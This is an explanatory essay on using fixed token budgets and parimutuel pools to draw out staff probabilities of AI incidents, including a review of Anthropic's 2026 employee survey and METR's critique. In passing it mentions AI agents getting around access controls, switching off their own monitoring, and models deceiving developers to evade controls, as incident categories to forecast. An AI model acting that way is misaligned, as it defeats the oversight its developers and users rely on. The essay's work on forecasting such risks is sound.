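# Using fixed budgets of tokens to elicit experts' probabilities of AI incidents

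## Why an AI developer might use tokens instead of a survey

A fixed-budget token exercise elicits probability estimates from a group of experts. An organiser gives each participant the same number of tokens to place on, or trade for, claims about what will happen by a stated date. When the date passes, claims on the outcome that occurred reward their holders and all other claims are worthless. Until then, the organiser infers the group's probability for each outcome from where the tokens have gone. Prediction markets and racetrack betting pools work the same way, except that a rich or reckless bettor can stake more money than everyone else.

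Before releasing a model, AI developers have to judge how likely it is to cause serious harm, often with no record of past incidents to estimate from. Their own employees know the most about the model, so the obvious approach is to ask them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked its employees in early 2026, and an outside reviewer later examined how it had done so.

### The Opus 4.6 survey

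Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as models become more capable. One of its thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Automated tests can rule out that ability as long as models fail them, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached the ceiling on most of the tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the decision about whether the model had crossed the threshold therefore rested primarily on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic deliberately included people in general research and infrastructure roles as well as the model's heaviest users.

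The central question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it carry out long tasks). Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with that view, such as that the model would probably fail at week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and later wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

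The published result was 0 out of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, listed it among the evidence for its judgment that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. But Anthropic called the rule-out more tenuous than for any earlier model and prepared a separate report on sabotage risk as a precaution.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, saw the questions and some unpublished details of the follow-up. Its main complaint, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was that the lowest probability anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same headline result as sixteen who each put it at 0.5%, though only the second group's estimates would be very reassuring.

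METR also thought the survey's wording was slanted. The title mentioned ASL-4, the stricter tier of safeguards at issue, and the first line described staff's answers as a main input in ruling that tier in or out. The key question was in a table of capabilities that Anthropic did not "expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these issues and the small sample minor, and worried more about whether staff can judge such things at all. Its own controlled trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people are calibrated about AI's effect on their work, where being calibrated means that events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

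Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied more risk, and METR pointed out that an employee may feel more pressure to be reassuring in a conversation than on a form. Even without that pressure, the follow-up could lower the number of worried staff but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one than Anthropic meant, but nobody asked them.

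One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person was clearly answering a different question, but METR thought the accurate summary after follow-up was fifteen answers below 50% and one person without a direct answer, rather than zero out of sixteen. When METR (2026) announced the review on 8 May, the original version listed the miscount as a significant issue. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

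METR wrote that it had no reason to expect that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them. It would therefore be wrong to cite this as a case of staff being pressured into recanting. METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because of its own test results and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. The survey was therefore a poor reason to believe a conclusion that was probably right. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi had responded "Yikes" to the reliance on an employee survey.

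### What Anthropic did next

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a second survey, about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Of eighteen participants, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave the model a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that talking with participants to clarify their answers would lower those numbers, as it had before, but published the answers without doing so.

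That is a real change, though Anthropic gave no reason for it. METR had sent the company a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, so the criticism may have contributed. It is less clear that the other weaknesses were fixed. The sample grew by two people. Anthropic reported the answers but not the options people chose from, so readers cannot tell whether "under 1%" was an option. Anthropic could have surveyed more people, since its *When AI builds itself* mentions a March 2026 poll of 130 employees in a passage on how much more productive staff felt.

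By June, the published evidence no longer included the question about replacing researchers. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's everyday use of the model, including a sample of 886 internal uses that it searched for telling failures. It also considered the trend in the model's benchmark scores and some internal measures of research speed that it did not publish. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the company's August report, describes CoBench, a test in which a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The best internal model scored 62.8%, below the 85% that Anthropic thinks would mark a full substitute for its research staff. Opinion had not disappeared entirely, as thezvi also remarks that substantial numbers of engineers now talk of replacing junior employees within months.

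According to the published record, the company has done more to move away from asking its staff than to fix its questionnaire. That may well be right for capabilities, which can be tested directly. But no benchmark shows whether an AI agent will delete a customer's data or leak a password before the summer. Tests and monitoring logs provide evidence, but somebody still has to weigh it, and most of the people who can do so work for the company.

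### The same question with tokens

None of Anthropic's accounts of these decisions describes a token exercise, so the example that follows is invented, down to the last number. A developer gives 20 members of its safety staff 100 tokens each. The equal allowance is their fixed budget: nobody can top it up, and nobody can cash tokens outside the exercise. The staff consider three outcomes for the next six months, which are no incident, a minor incident and a serious incident. If both kinds of incident happen, the serious one decides the outcome. Suppose the 2,000 tokens end up like this:

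| Outcome (invented example) | Tokens placed | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 1,700 | 85% |
| Minor incident | 240 | 12% |
| Serious incident | 60 | 3% |

Each token on an outcome is an outcome claim, which pays its holder if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. If a minor incident occurs during the six months, 240 claims pay and 1,760 do not. Someone has to decide which outcome occurred, a decision called the settlement. If a panel rules that a borderline event was serious rather than minor, the 60 claims on a serious incident pay and the 240 on a minor one become worthless.

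The price of a claim is its cost divided by what it pays. In a pool (or parimutuel) mechanism, participants can't take back the tokens they place, and the holders of the winning outcome share a prize. The price of an outcome is its share of all tokens, which is 3% for a serious incident in the table. In a trading design, participants buy and sell claims with one another or with a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it by a fixed formula after each trade. A claim that costs 3 points and pays 100 has a price of 3%.

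The trading version shows most clearly why someone might read a price as a probability. A participant who believes that a serious incident has a 10% chance expects the claim to pay 10 points on average, so buying it for 3 brings an expected gain of 7. People with that belief have a reason to buy as long as they have budget left, and their buying pushes the price up. Anyone who thinks the chance is 1% has a reason to sell. The price settles somewhere among the traders' beliefs, but exactly where depends on their budgets, their attitudes to risk and the payout rules.

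Trading should also keep prices consistent with each other. A complete set contains one claim on each of the three possible outcomes. Exactly one claim will pay, so the set is worth 100 points whatever happens. If the claims cost 80, 12 and 3 points, a participant could buy all three for 95 and make a certain profit of 5, so trade should push the prices back toward a sum of 100%. A survey has no such check, so people can tell one questioner that an incident is unlikely and another that the absence of an incident is unlikely.

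Low prices need extra care because in many betting markets, unlikely outcomes happen less often than their prices imply, a pattern called long-shot bias. If outcomes priced at 3% happened only 1% of the time, the table would overstate the risk of a serious incident threefold.

### What "without direct scoring" means

The usual way to reward good forecasters is to ask them for a probability and grade it with a formula called a scoring rule. The Brier score, one of the oldest, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a serious incident a 3% chance gets a penalty of 0.0009 if none occurs and 0.9409 if one does. The rule is proper, which means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% expects a penalty of 0.0900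 if they say 10% and 0.0949 if they say 3%.

Participants in a token exercise don't state probabilities, so there are none to grade, but their payoffs still depend on the outcome. A participant who thinks a serious incident has a 10% chance, but doesn't buy a claim priced at 3% for fear of seeming alarmist, gives up an expected gain of 7% of the claim's payout. On a questionnaire, the same participant could hold back for the same reason and lose nothing.

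Rewards for accuracy may do little to stop experts from understating a risk. Under the Brier score, an expert who believes 10% but reports 3% raises their expected penalty by only 0.0049, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1. Tokens have the same weakness, because a claim on a rare event nearly always expires worthless, and a manager's displeasure may be much more certain than the payoff. Tokens also do little by themselves to hide an expert's view. Any colleague who sees 10 of 100 tokens on "serious incident" will take them for a 10% forecast, even where the rules make that a poor reading.

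### Evidence, pressure and copying

Suppose that Ines, one of the twenty participants, ran a test last week in which an AI agent got around its access controls, and nobody else has read the logs. An outsider with only public information might put the probability of a serious incident at 2%, which is the public baseline. Ines puts it at 10% because she has private information, meaning evidence about the outcome that some participants hold and others do not. The organiser runs the exercise mainly to draw out this information, since they could have looked up the public baseline without asking anyone.

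Now suppose that Ines would have put 10 tokens on a serious incident, but she puts down 2 because the head of her department can see every allocation and has already told the board that the launch is safe. This is social pressure, which covers anything that changes an allocation because of how others will see or treat the participant, rather than because of evidence. A wish to look sensible in front of colleagues is enough, even if there is no threat and no boss involved.

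Tom, who has seen no logs, notices that the price of a serious incident has risen from 3% to 5%. He guesses that somebody knows something and buys a few claims himself. This is herding, which means copying others in the belief that they may know more. It can be reasonable, and Tom isn't yielding to anyone. Any harm falls on the organiser, because if five more people reason as he does, one set of logs will have moved the price six times and the result will look like wide agreement.

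When colleagues give similar answers, outsiders find it hard to tell whether they share evidence or don't want to contradict a house opinion. METR (2026) surveyed people on how far AI had raised the value of their work, and its own staff gave the lowest figures of any subgroup. METR suspected that its staff had in mind its past findings of a gap between how productive AI makes people feel and how productive it makes them. If so, the low figures came from shared evidence, but a house opinion that nobody wanted to contradict would have produced the same result. An organiser who wants to distinguish the two explanations has to design a test in advance.

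Wording can also distort answers without any social pressure. If a table's heading says that the company doesn't expect to see the capabilities listed, it can lower even an answer given in complete secrecy, because it puts a low figure in the reader's mind. Careless wording on a token claim would have the same effect.

### What tokens would have changed in February 2026

Most of METR's recommendations don't require tokens. It suggested adding an answer option below 1% or letting respondents write any percentage. Free choice of a percentage allows finer answers than a budget of 100 tokens, where the smallest step is 1%. METR also asked for neutral wording, a better description of how much access each respondent had had to the model, and a larger sample. Using tokens would not make up for having only sixteen respondents.

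Tokens offer some advantages that a better questionnaire would not. They give people a motive to forecast accurately, though it may be a weak one. They also give people more reason to study the definition before they answer, because they stand to lose by misreading it. Anthropic found that some of the five had been forecasting a different threshold from the one it meant. Tokens in a pool also stay where people put them, so a later conversation could still have taught Anthropic something about the five, but it could not have turned their answers into a zero. However, an organiser who can see names could message whoever holds the most claims on a serious incident, and staff who expect that message will feel pressure before they place any tokens.

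Tokens would not have worked for the question Anthropic asked, which was whether its model could be made into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Unless the company spent those months seriously trying, nobody would learn the answer and no panel could have settled the claims. Tokens would have required a question that somebody could check in May.

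## Writing claims about AI incidents that can be settled

Nobody could settle the three outcomes in the invented exercise as written, either. "Serious incident" doesn't specify a level of harm, so twenty staff members could each be forecasting a different event.

The same problem affects a public market on the play-money site Manifold, ProjectVictory's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* Traders put 47% on a serious incident "directly attributed to misaligned agent behavior", meaning an AI agent pursuing goals that neither its users nor its developers intended. "Serious" fairly clearly meant a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. But ProjectVictory, who would decide the outcome, required unambiguous proof that the system had acted maliciously and on purpose. The commenter WilliamGunn replied that nothing would ever meet that standard. The 47% therefore mixes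 the chance of the event with the chance that ProjectVictory would accept the evidence. A trader could arrive at 47% by thinking the event 90% likely and ProjectVictory 52% likely to accept the evidence if it happened, or by thinking the event 47% likely and having no doubts about the ruling.

Another claim, on deadly incidents with autonomous military equipment, stood at 56%. A trader wondered whether reports from Ukraine meant it had already come true, and ProjectVictory offered to settle it if someone posted a link to a qualifying event. The 56% therefore partly reflected the chance that anyone would post one.

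The market's thirteen prices add up to 685%. The total can exceed 100% because each price was for a separate yes-or-no question, and one event could make several of them resolve "yes". But nobody could work out the chance of a year without incidents from these prices. This copy of the market closed without a ruling because it was a duplicate.

### Definitions an organiser could borrow

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest definition. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. An event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, such as a near miss, is a hazard. An organiser has to decide early whether near misses count as incidents, and excluding them, as the OECD does, is sensible.

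The rest of the definition is too broad to bet on, because it counts copyright violations and damage to a firm's reputation as harm. A claim that an AI incident will happen somewhere in the world is therefore almost certain to come true. The OECD's categories also overlap, because every serious incident is also an incident. Outcome claims can't overlap, because a death would then earn points for the holders of both the minor and the serious claim, and a complete set would no longer be worth exactly 100 points. The rule that the worst event decides the outcome solves this, but the organiser still has to define "serious", which the OECD leaves to each jurisdiction.

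The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is more specific. It obliges developers of the most computationally expensive models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
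- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk

The whistleblower part of SB 53 has its own definition of "critical safety incident", which adds property damage to the first item. A theft of weights that causes $10 million in property damage and injures nobody is a critical safety incident only under that part, so a claim that cites the law has to cite the section.

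The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. *Article 73* obliges providers of high-risk systems to report such incidents, and under *Article 113* this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so it is doubtful whether Article 73 binds anyone yet. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate reporting duty since August 2025.

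Public databases are the remaining option. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that the best-known database, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports of alleged harms.

| Possible anchor | Must harm have occurred? | Who can see the record? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, an allegation is enough | Anyone |
| OECD incident | Yes | Anyone, for events in the OECD's online monitor |
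| SB 53 critical safety incident | Yes, except when a model deceives its developer | State officials; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
| EU serious incident | Yes, with a partial exception for fundamental rights | Regulators |

The last column matters most for settlement. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027 and will combine reports without naming companies. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain the reports through records requests, and legislators' copies may have trade secrets removed. An outsider therefore can't use the legal reports to settle a claim about one company. The company could, since it knows what it has filed, but then the experts would partly be forecasting what its lawyers decide to file.

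For a claim about the whole industry, the best test is probably whether a named public database lists the incident by a set date, although the experts' probabilities will then also reflect how the database's editors tend to choose what to list. A developer asking about its own systems should set its own thresholds for what counts as an incident.

### One vague claim, rewritten

Gomez and colleagues object that California's thresholds are clear but exclude a wide range of less severe incidents. For example, a breach that affects 10,000 users and does documented psychological harm would not count. They prefer the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms, which use several moderate thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, at least two member states, or a cost above €100,000. A panel can check numbers like these against records a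 company is likely to keep anyway.

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, an essay in the newsletter Empiricrafting, argues that a contract fails if it depends on whether AI "caused" something, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI. It proposes betting on published statistics and leaving AI out of the wording. A claim about an AI incident has to mention AI, but it can be about what the system did, which logs record, rather than whether a human would have made the same mistake.

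An invented example of a vague claim is "There will be a serious safety incident in the next six months." In the rewritten version, also invented, an event qualifies if it begins between 1 January and 30 June, happens outside a test, and leaves records showing that one of the company's AI agents took the action that did the damage. Events with the same root cause count as one, and their damage is added together. The worst event that a panel has confirmed by 30 September decides the outcome.

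| Outcome claim (invented) | Pays if |
|---|---|
| Serious incident | An event kills someone or puts them in hospital, exposes or permanently deletes the data of at least 10,000 customers, stops a service for at least 100,000 customers for over 24 hours, or costs over $1 million to put right |
| Minor incident | No event is serious, but at least one injures someone, exposes or permanently deletes any customer's data, stops a service for over an hour, or costs over $10,000 to put right |
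| No incident | Anything else happens, including near misses and events the panel can't confirm in time |

The test that worried Ines, in which an agent got around its access controls, would not count under this wording. She can still use it as evidence about the next six months when she places her tokens.

Continuous harms fit this format badly. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A claim that "an incident" of this kind will occur is either true on the first day or impossible to date. A better question is whether the measured rate will pass a stated level, with no changes to the measurement allowed before settlement.

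Before handing out tokens, the organiser should test the wording on past events. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for referring incidents to international authorities on ten cases. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert and three for neither. The test also showed that their severity scale had no way to combine scores from different categories of harm. Sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots each scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never reached 4 in any. The wording isn't ready if two colleagues classify ten old incidents separately and disagree about three.

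### Settling the claims

The three months between the end of June and the end of September allow time for the facts to be reported. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, gives developers between 2 and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. An update could easily change the number of affected customers, which may separate a minor incident from a serious one. A later cut-off would catch more of these changes, but participants would wait longer for their reward and more of them would have left the company.

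Nobody who holds tokens should sit on the panel, and neither should the head of department who told the board that the launch was safe. Three people would be enough, with at least one from outside the company. They need the right to read incident tickets, logs and customer complaints, and they should also check sources outside the company. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* tells developers to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, which is a reasonable list for a panel too. When the evidence leaves real doubt about which band applies, the simplest rule is to use the lower one, and participants can allow for that in advance.

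Some of the evidence will be confidential. The panel can read it in full and publish only the outcome and the threshold that decided it. Participants then have to trust the ruling, which is the main reason for having an outsider. Twenty employees could also learn of a serious data leak from the ruling before customers hear of it, so the panel may have to delay its announcement until the company has told customers and regulators.

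Evidence that turns up after 30 September should not change the payouts. If it could, the organiser would have to take prizes back, and holders of losing claims would have a reason to reopen old cases for years. But the organiser should keep a separate record of what happened and correct it whenever new evidence arrives. Anyone who later checks the prices' accuracy should use that record.

### Incidents that nobody finds

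Participants forecast which incidents the panel will confirm, and these will be fewer than the incidents that occur. If only 60% of serious incidents come to light by the cut-off, a price of 3% corresponds to a 5% chance that one occurs. If detection improves to 90% before the next round and the risk stays the same, the price should rise from 3% to 4.5%, which could be mistaken for an increase in risk.

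The company can estimate its detection rate by planting harmless mock incidents, such as an agent that leaks fake customer records, and counting how many its ordinary procedures catch. This takes staff time and gives only a rough estimate. If the procedures catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%, so a 3% probability that the company detects an incident could mean a risk of between 3.7% and 8.3% that one occurs. The mock incidents will also resemble those that somebody has already thought of, so the detection rate may be different for unforeseen ones.

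For some harms, it is better to write the claim about an earlier event. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but never learn what the thieves do with them. A claim about the theft can be settled without knowing what harm followed, but it is settled the same way whether the theft has no consequences or leads to a disaster.

### Participants who can change the outcome

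The Empiricrafting essay also advises choosing quantities too large for any one trader to influence, such as national employment in an occupation. But one engineer can influence a single company's incident figures by preventing an incident, causing one by leaving a permission open, or recording a serious one as minor.

Concealment is a more realistic worry than sabotage, which seems far-fetched for a small prize. In the invented exercise, 1,700 of the 2,000 tokens are on "no incident", so most participants would gain if a borderline event never reached the panel. Their bonuses and reputations may also give them a reason to conceal it, probably a stronger one than the tokens do.

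The organiser can exclude anyone who classifies incidents or controls the safeguards, but those people often know the most. Small prizes reduce the temptation to influence the outcome, but they also reduce the reward for careful forecasting. Asking about incidents at any of ten companies makes the outcome harder to influence, but makes knowledge of any one company less useful. For a developer, small prizes and an independent audit of incident records seem the best compromise, since they let well-informed people take part. Participants should also have to report dangers through the normal channels before they place tokens, so that nobody gains by withholding a warning.

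### Prices that prompt precautions

A forecaster at Sentinel, a group that monitors large-scale risks, describes threats as somewhat "anti-inductive" in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*. People prepare for the dangers they expect, and an attacker may then choose a different one. The same essay proposes commitments that release money for a response when a trusted forecast reaches, for example, 5%, 50% or 75%. This is a good use of a forecast, but the forecast can look wrong if the response prevents the incident.

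Suppose that the chance of a serious incident is 12% without extra precautions and 1% with them, and that the developer has promised to take them if the price of a claim that the incident will happen reaches 10%. Below 10%, the claim is worth 12%, so people should buy. At 10% or above, it is worth 1%, so they should sell. No price is stable, and in a trading design the price will probably hover just under 10%, where the developer takes no extra precautions. If it does reach 10%, the precautions work and the people who bought the claim to warn of the incident lose their tokens.

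A conditional claim deals with this because it is settled only if the developer takes no extra precautions. Otherwise, the organiser returns everyone's tokens. The claim needs to define "extra precautions" as exactly as it defines the incident, perhaps with a list that includes delaying the launch and withdrawing the agent's access to customer data. The organiser also cannot check the forecast when it led the developer to act.

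Conditional prices can also mislead in a subtler way, because the developer's decision may depend on the risk. Suppose the developer also holds a private review. Half the time it finds a problem, the risk without precautions is 20%, and the developer takes precautions. Otherwise the risk is 2% and it takes none. The claim is void if the developer takes precautions, so well-informed participants would price it at 2%. Yet a developer that skipped precautions without holding the review would face a risk of 11%. The price reflects the risk only in cases where the developer decides against precautions, but a manager may read it as the risk of skipping them whatever the review would find. Choosing at random whether to take precautions would remove this discrepancy, but no responsible developer would do that with a serious danger. Closing the exercise before the review doesn't help either, because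 participants still know which cases will count.

### Payoffs after a catastrophe

A commenter on the Sentinel forecaster's essay had seen people on a funding site explain why they bet against extinction from AI: "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead." Nobody can collect winnings from a bet on extinction, so its price can stay near zero whatever people believe. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a short post on drawing out insiders' knowledge of AI labs, lists the same problem for traders who expect their property to be seized.

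Lesser disasters cause the same problem to a smaller degree. If Ines thinks that a serious incident has a 10% chance, and that one in five such incidents would close the company before it paid anyone, the claim is worth 8 points to her instead of 10. The discount is largest for the worst outcomes, which the organiser most wants to hear about.

One remedy is to write claims about milder events that tend to come first, such as an attempted theft of model weights or an agent switching off its own monitoring outside a test. These events are also more frequent, so the organiser learns sooner whether the prices are accurate. Public health authorities do something similar. Gomez and colleagues note that the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. "Near miss" is too vague for a claim, since the EU code defines it as a situation in which a serious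 incident could have materialised but didn't, and a panel might never agree on what could have happened.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the listed events takes an extra step of guesswork. If the tokens imply a 20% chance of an attempted theft, and one attempt in fifty leads to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe by that route is 0.4%. The one-in-fifty figure has to come from somewhere other than the tokens. A catastrophe can also happen without any of the listed events, and a claim about that possibility can't be usefully settled.

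## Placing tokens in a shared pool

Once the claims have clear wording and a panel to rule on them, the organiser needs a way for twenty people to put tokens on them. The simplest way is a pool, the system most racetracks use. With a pool, participants don't need anyone to trade with, a shared spreadsheet can do the arithmetic, and the organiser knows the total cost in advance.

The invented developer could run its pool in the last week before the six months begin. On Monday morning, each of the 20 participants receives 100 tokens. One token buys one ticket on "no incident", "minor incident" or "serious incident". Participants cannot return or exchange tickets. A page that everyone can see shows the number of tickets on each outcome and updates after every purchase. The pool closes at noon on Friday. When the panel announces the outcome, the people who hold tickets on it share a $2,000 prize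 in proportion to how many of those tickets they hold.

The rewritten definitions count near misses and unconfirmed events as "no incident", so that outcome might attract more tokens than it did under the vague wording. Suppose the final count is:

| Outcome (invented example) | Tickets | Price | Prize per ticket if it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 1,800 | 90% | $1.11 |
| Minor incident | 160 | 8% | $12.50 |
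| Serious incident | 40 | 2% | $50.00 |

If a serious incident occurred, someone with 10 of the 40 tickets on that outcome would receive $500 of the $2,000 prize. The developer pays out the full prize whichever outcome occurs, unless nobody holds a ticket on it. The developer should announce beforehand what it will do with the prize in that case.

At these totals, a participant who gives a serious incident a 4% chance expects a ticket on it to bring in $2 (4% of $50). If they give a minor incident 8% and no incident 88%, tickets on those outcomes have expected prizes of $1.00 and $0.98, so they should put their next token on a serious incident. More generally, a ticket's expected prize in this pool is $1 times the participant's probability divided by the price, so participants gain by buying tickets on outcomes they think are priced too low.

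But every new ticket on an outcome also reduces the prize per ticket. Suppose this participant arrives last, after 19 colleagues have placed their 1,900 tokens in the proportions 90% on no incident, 8% on a minor one and 2% on a serious one. She would maximize her expected winnings by putting about 19 tokens on a serious incident, 8 on a minor one and 73 on none. This raises the share of tokens on a serious incident from 2% to about 2.8%, still well below the 4% probability she assigns to it. Her 19 tokens don't represent a 19% probability, and inferring her actual belief from them requires knowing where everyone else's tokens are.

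Participants with no opinion can place their tokens in the same proportions as the running total, which leaves the prices unchanged. If the final totals are as in the table, 90 tickets on no incident, 8 on a minor one and 2 on a serious one win $100 whichever outcome occurs. If one participant who would have copied the total instead split the tokens evenly, buying 34, 33 and 33 tickets, the price of a serious incident would rise from 2% to 3.6%. Unused tokens are worthless, so even people with nothing to contribute have a reason to place theirs. The organiser should explain how to copy the total or offer a button that does it for them.

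A developer with more than one question also has to decide whether to give people a separate budget for each. Suppose it asks about data leaks and service outages. If everyone gets 100 tokens per question, the network engineers have as much influence as the privacy team on the pool's probability of a data leak. If everyone instead gets 200 tokens to divide as they like, the privacy team could put most of theirs into the data leak question, but the engineers could do the same because its prize looked easier to win. Separate budgets are easier to interpret, and the developer can let people skip a question they know nothing about.

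### Why informed people wait

A claim bought from a market maker pays a fixed amount, but the value of a ticket in a pool depends on how many tickets other people buy later. Suppose Ines, who has seen the worrying logs, buys 20 tickets on a serious incident on Monday, when her colleagues hold another 20. If nobody follows her, she stands to win half the prize, or $1,000. If her colleagues notice the jump and buy 60 more, she stands to win $400. She would do better to wait until 11:59 on Friday. But if everyone with evidence waits, nobody has time to learn from anyone else's tickets.

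*The Timing of Bets and the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) mathematically derives the incentive for small bettors with private information to bet late. The paper uses this incentive to explain why late bets at racetracks are more informative than early ones and why outsiders attract too many bets. A rush of last-minute money on one horse is evidence that the horse is good, but betting closes before anyone can respond. The final odds therefore understate the favourite's chance of winning and overstate the outsiders' chances. In the model, informed bettors profit from people who bet for fun. On a safety team, they could profit in much the same way from a colleague who splits tokens evenly to get the exercise over with.

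Bluffing is another way to hide information. Ines could buy five tickets on a minor incident early in the week, hoping others will infer that she knows something and buy the same tickets, and then put her remaining tokens on a serious incident on Friday. The bluff uses up five tokens, since she can't take them back, but the misleading prices may harm the organiser much more than the lost tokens harm her.

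*Parimutuel betting markets as information aggregation devices* (Plott, Wit and Yang, 2003) reports experiments in which participants received private clues about which outcome would win. In both a simple betting environment and a complicated one, the final prices combined information scattered among the bettors, although how well they did so depended on the standard of comparison. Waiting and bluffing both hindered this. Participants delayed their bets even though the experimenters ended the betting at a random moment, which should have made waiting risky.

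In the simple environment, the prices best fitted a model in which everybody learns as much as possible from everyone else's bets. In the complicated environment, models in which people use only their own clues fitted better. Kálovcová and Ortmann (2009), in *Understanding the Plott-Wit-Yang Paradox*, studied how bets could combine people's information if people apparently weren't learning from one another. The original data had been lost, so they ran the experiment again. They concluded that the paradox probably came from analysing the bettors as a group rather than one by one.

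A pool can also combine evidence without anyone learning from the running total. If ten people each back the outcome their own clues favour, the outcome supported by the most clues will usually get the most tickets. A show of hands would usually pick the same outcome, so a pool outperforming its individual members isn't by itself a reason to prefer it to a survey of the same people.

### Rising prices and a second round

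In *Design Improved Parimutuel-type Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, Axelrod, Kulick and colleagues (2007) tried two remedies for waiting and bluffing. They ran seven sessions at the California Institute of Technology, each with 9 to 19 students. In every round, a computer picked one of six letters at random, and the students bet on which letter it was.

Each student received three private signals. Each signal showed the true letter with probability 1/3 and each of the five wrong letters with probability 2/15. A student who saw A three times could be 75.8% sure of A. Two As and a B gave a probability of 49.0% for A and 19.6% for B, and three different letters gave 23.8% for each. Hardly any student could be confident alone, but a group of ten had thirty signals, which were nearly always enough to identify the letter.

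The first remedy was to charge more for later bets. Betting lasted two minutes, and the price of a ticket rose by one franc (the laboratory's currency) per second, from 90 to 210. In six of the seven sessions, each student had 4,500 francs to spend in a round, including a loan of 2,700. That was enough for 50 tickets at the start or 21 at the end. The experimenters added a bonus to all the money spent in the round and divided the total among the winning tickets. Students could keep whatever they didn't spend.

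The second remedy was to repeat the betting. In 42 cases, the experimenters closed the first round without revealing the winner, then opened a second round with the same true letter, the same signals and a separate prize. By then, everyone had seen the final prices from the first round.

In the 48 rounds without a repeat, the letter with the highest price won about 71% of the time. Someone who saw all the signals and picked the most frequent letter would have been right about 98% of the time. If they had relied only on their own signals, students with two matching signals would have been right about 51% of the time, and those with three about 90%. The 90% is higher than the pool's 71%, but too few students had three matching signals for the difference to be statistically significant.

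An outsider would therefore have done much better to follow the pool than to ask a random student. But the gap between 71% and 98% is large. If Ines is willing to show her logs to the other nineteen, the developer should have her do that, since it would probably provide most of the benefit with less effort. A pool is for evidence that people can't or won't share, including hunches they would struggle to put into a report.

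Repeating the betting changed the prices more clearly than it changed the number of correct picks. The top-priced letter won in 27 of the 42 first rounds and in 30 of the 42 repeats, a difference that could easily be luck. Its average price was 72.8% in the repeats, up from 62.8% across all first rounds, including those that were never repeated. Axelrod and colleagues count the higher prices as an improvement in accuracy, which holds only if the favourites win often enough to justify them. In the repeats they did, winning 71.4% of the time.

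The evidence that the new design picks winners better than the old one is weaker. Axelrod and colleagues compared their results with the rounds in which Plott and colleagues had used the same signals with a constant ticket price and no repeats. Axelrod and colleagues' pools ranked the winner higher on average, but the only statistically significant difference was that, in the repeated rounds, the winner was more often among the three highest-priced letters.

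### Using the two remedies at a developer

Rising prices suit a two-minute experiment, in which nobody learns anything new from outside, better than a working week. If a ticket cost one token on Monday and two on Friday, an engineer who found a worrying log on Friday morning could buy only half as many tickets as someone who bought on Monday, so the newest evidence would count least. A developer that wants to discourage waiting should probably give everyone a week to read the claims and look for evidence, then open the pool for an hour and let the price rise during that hour.

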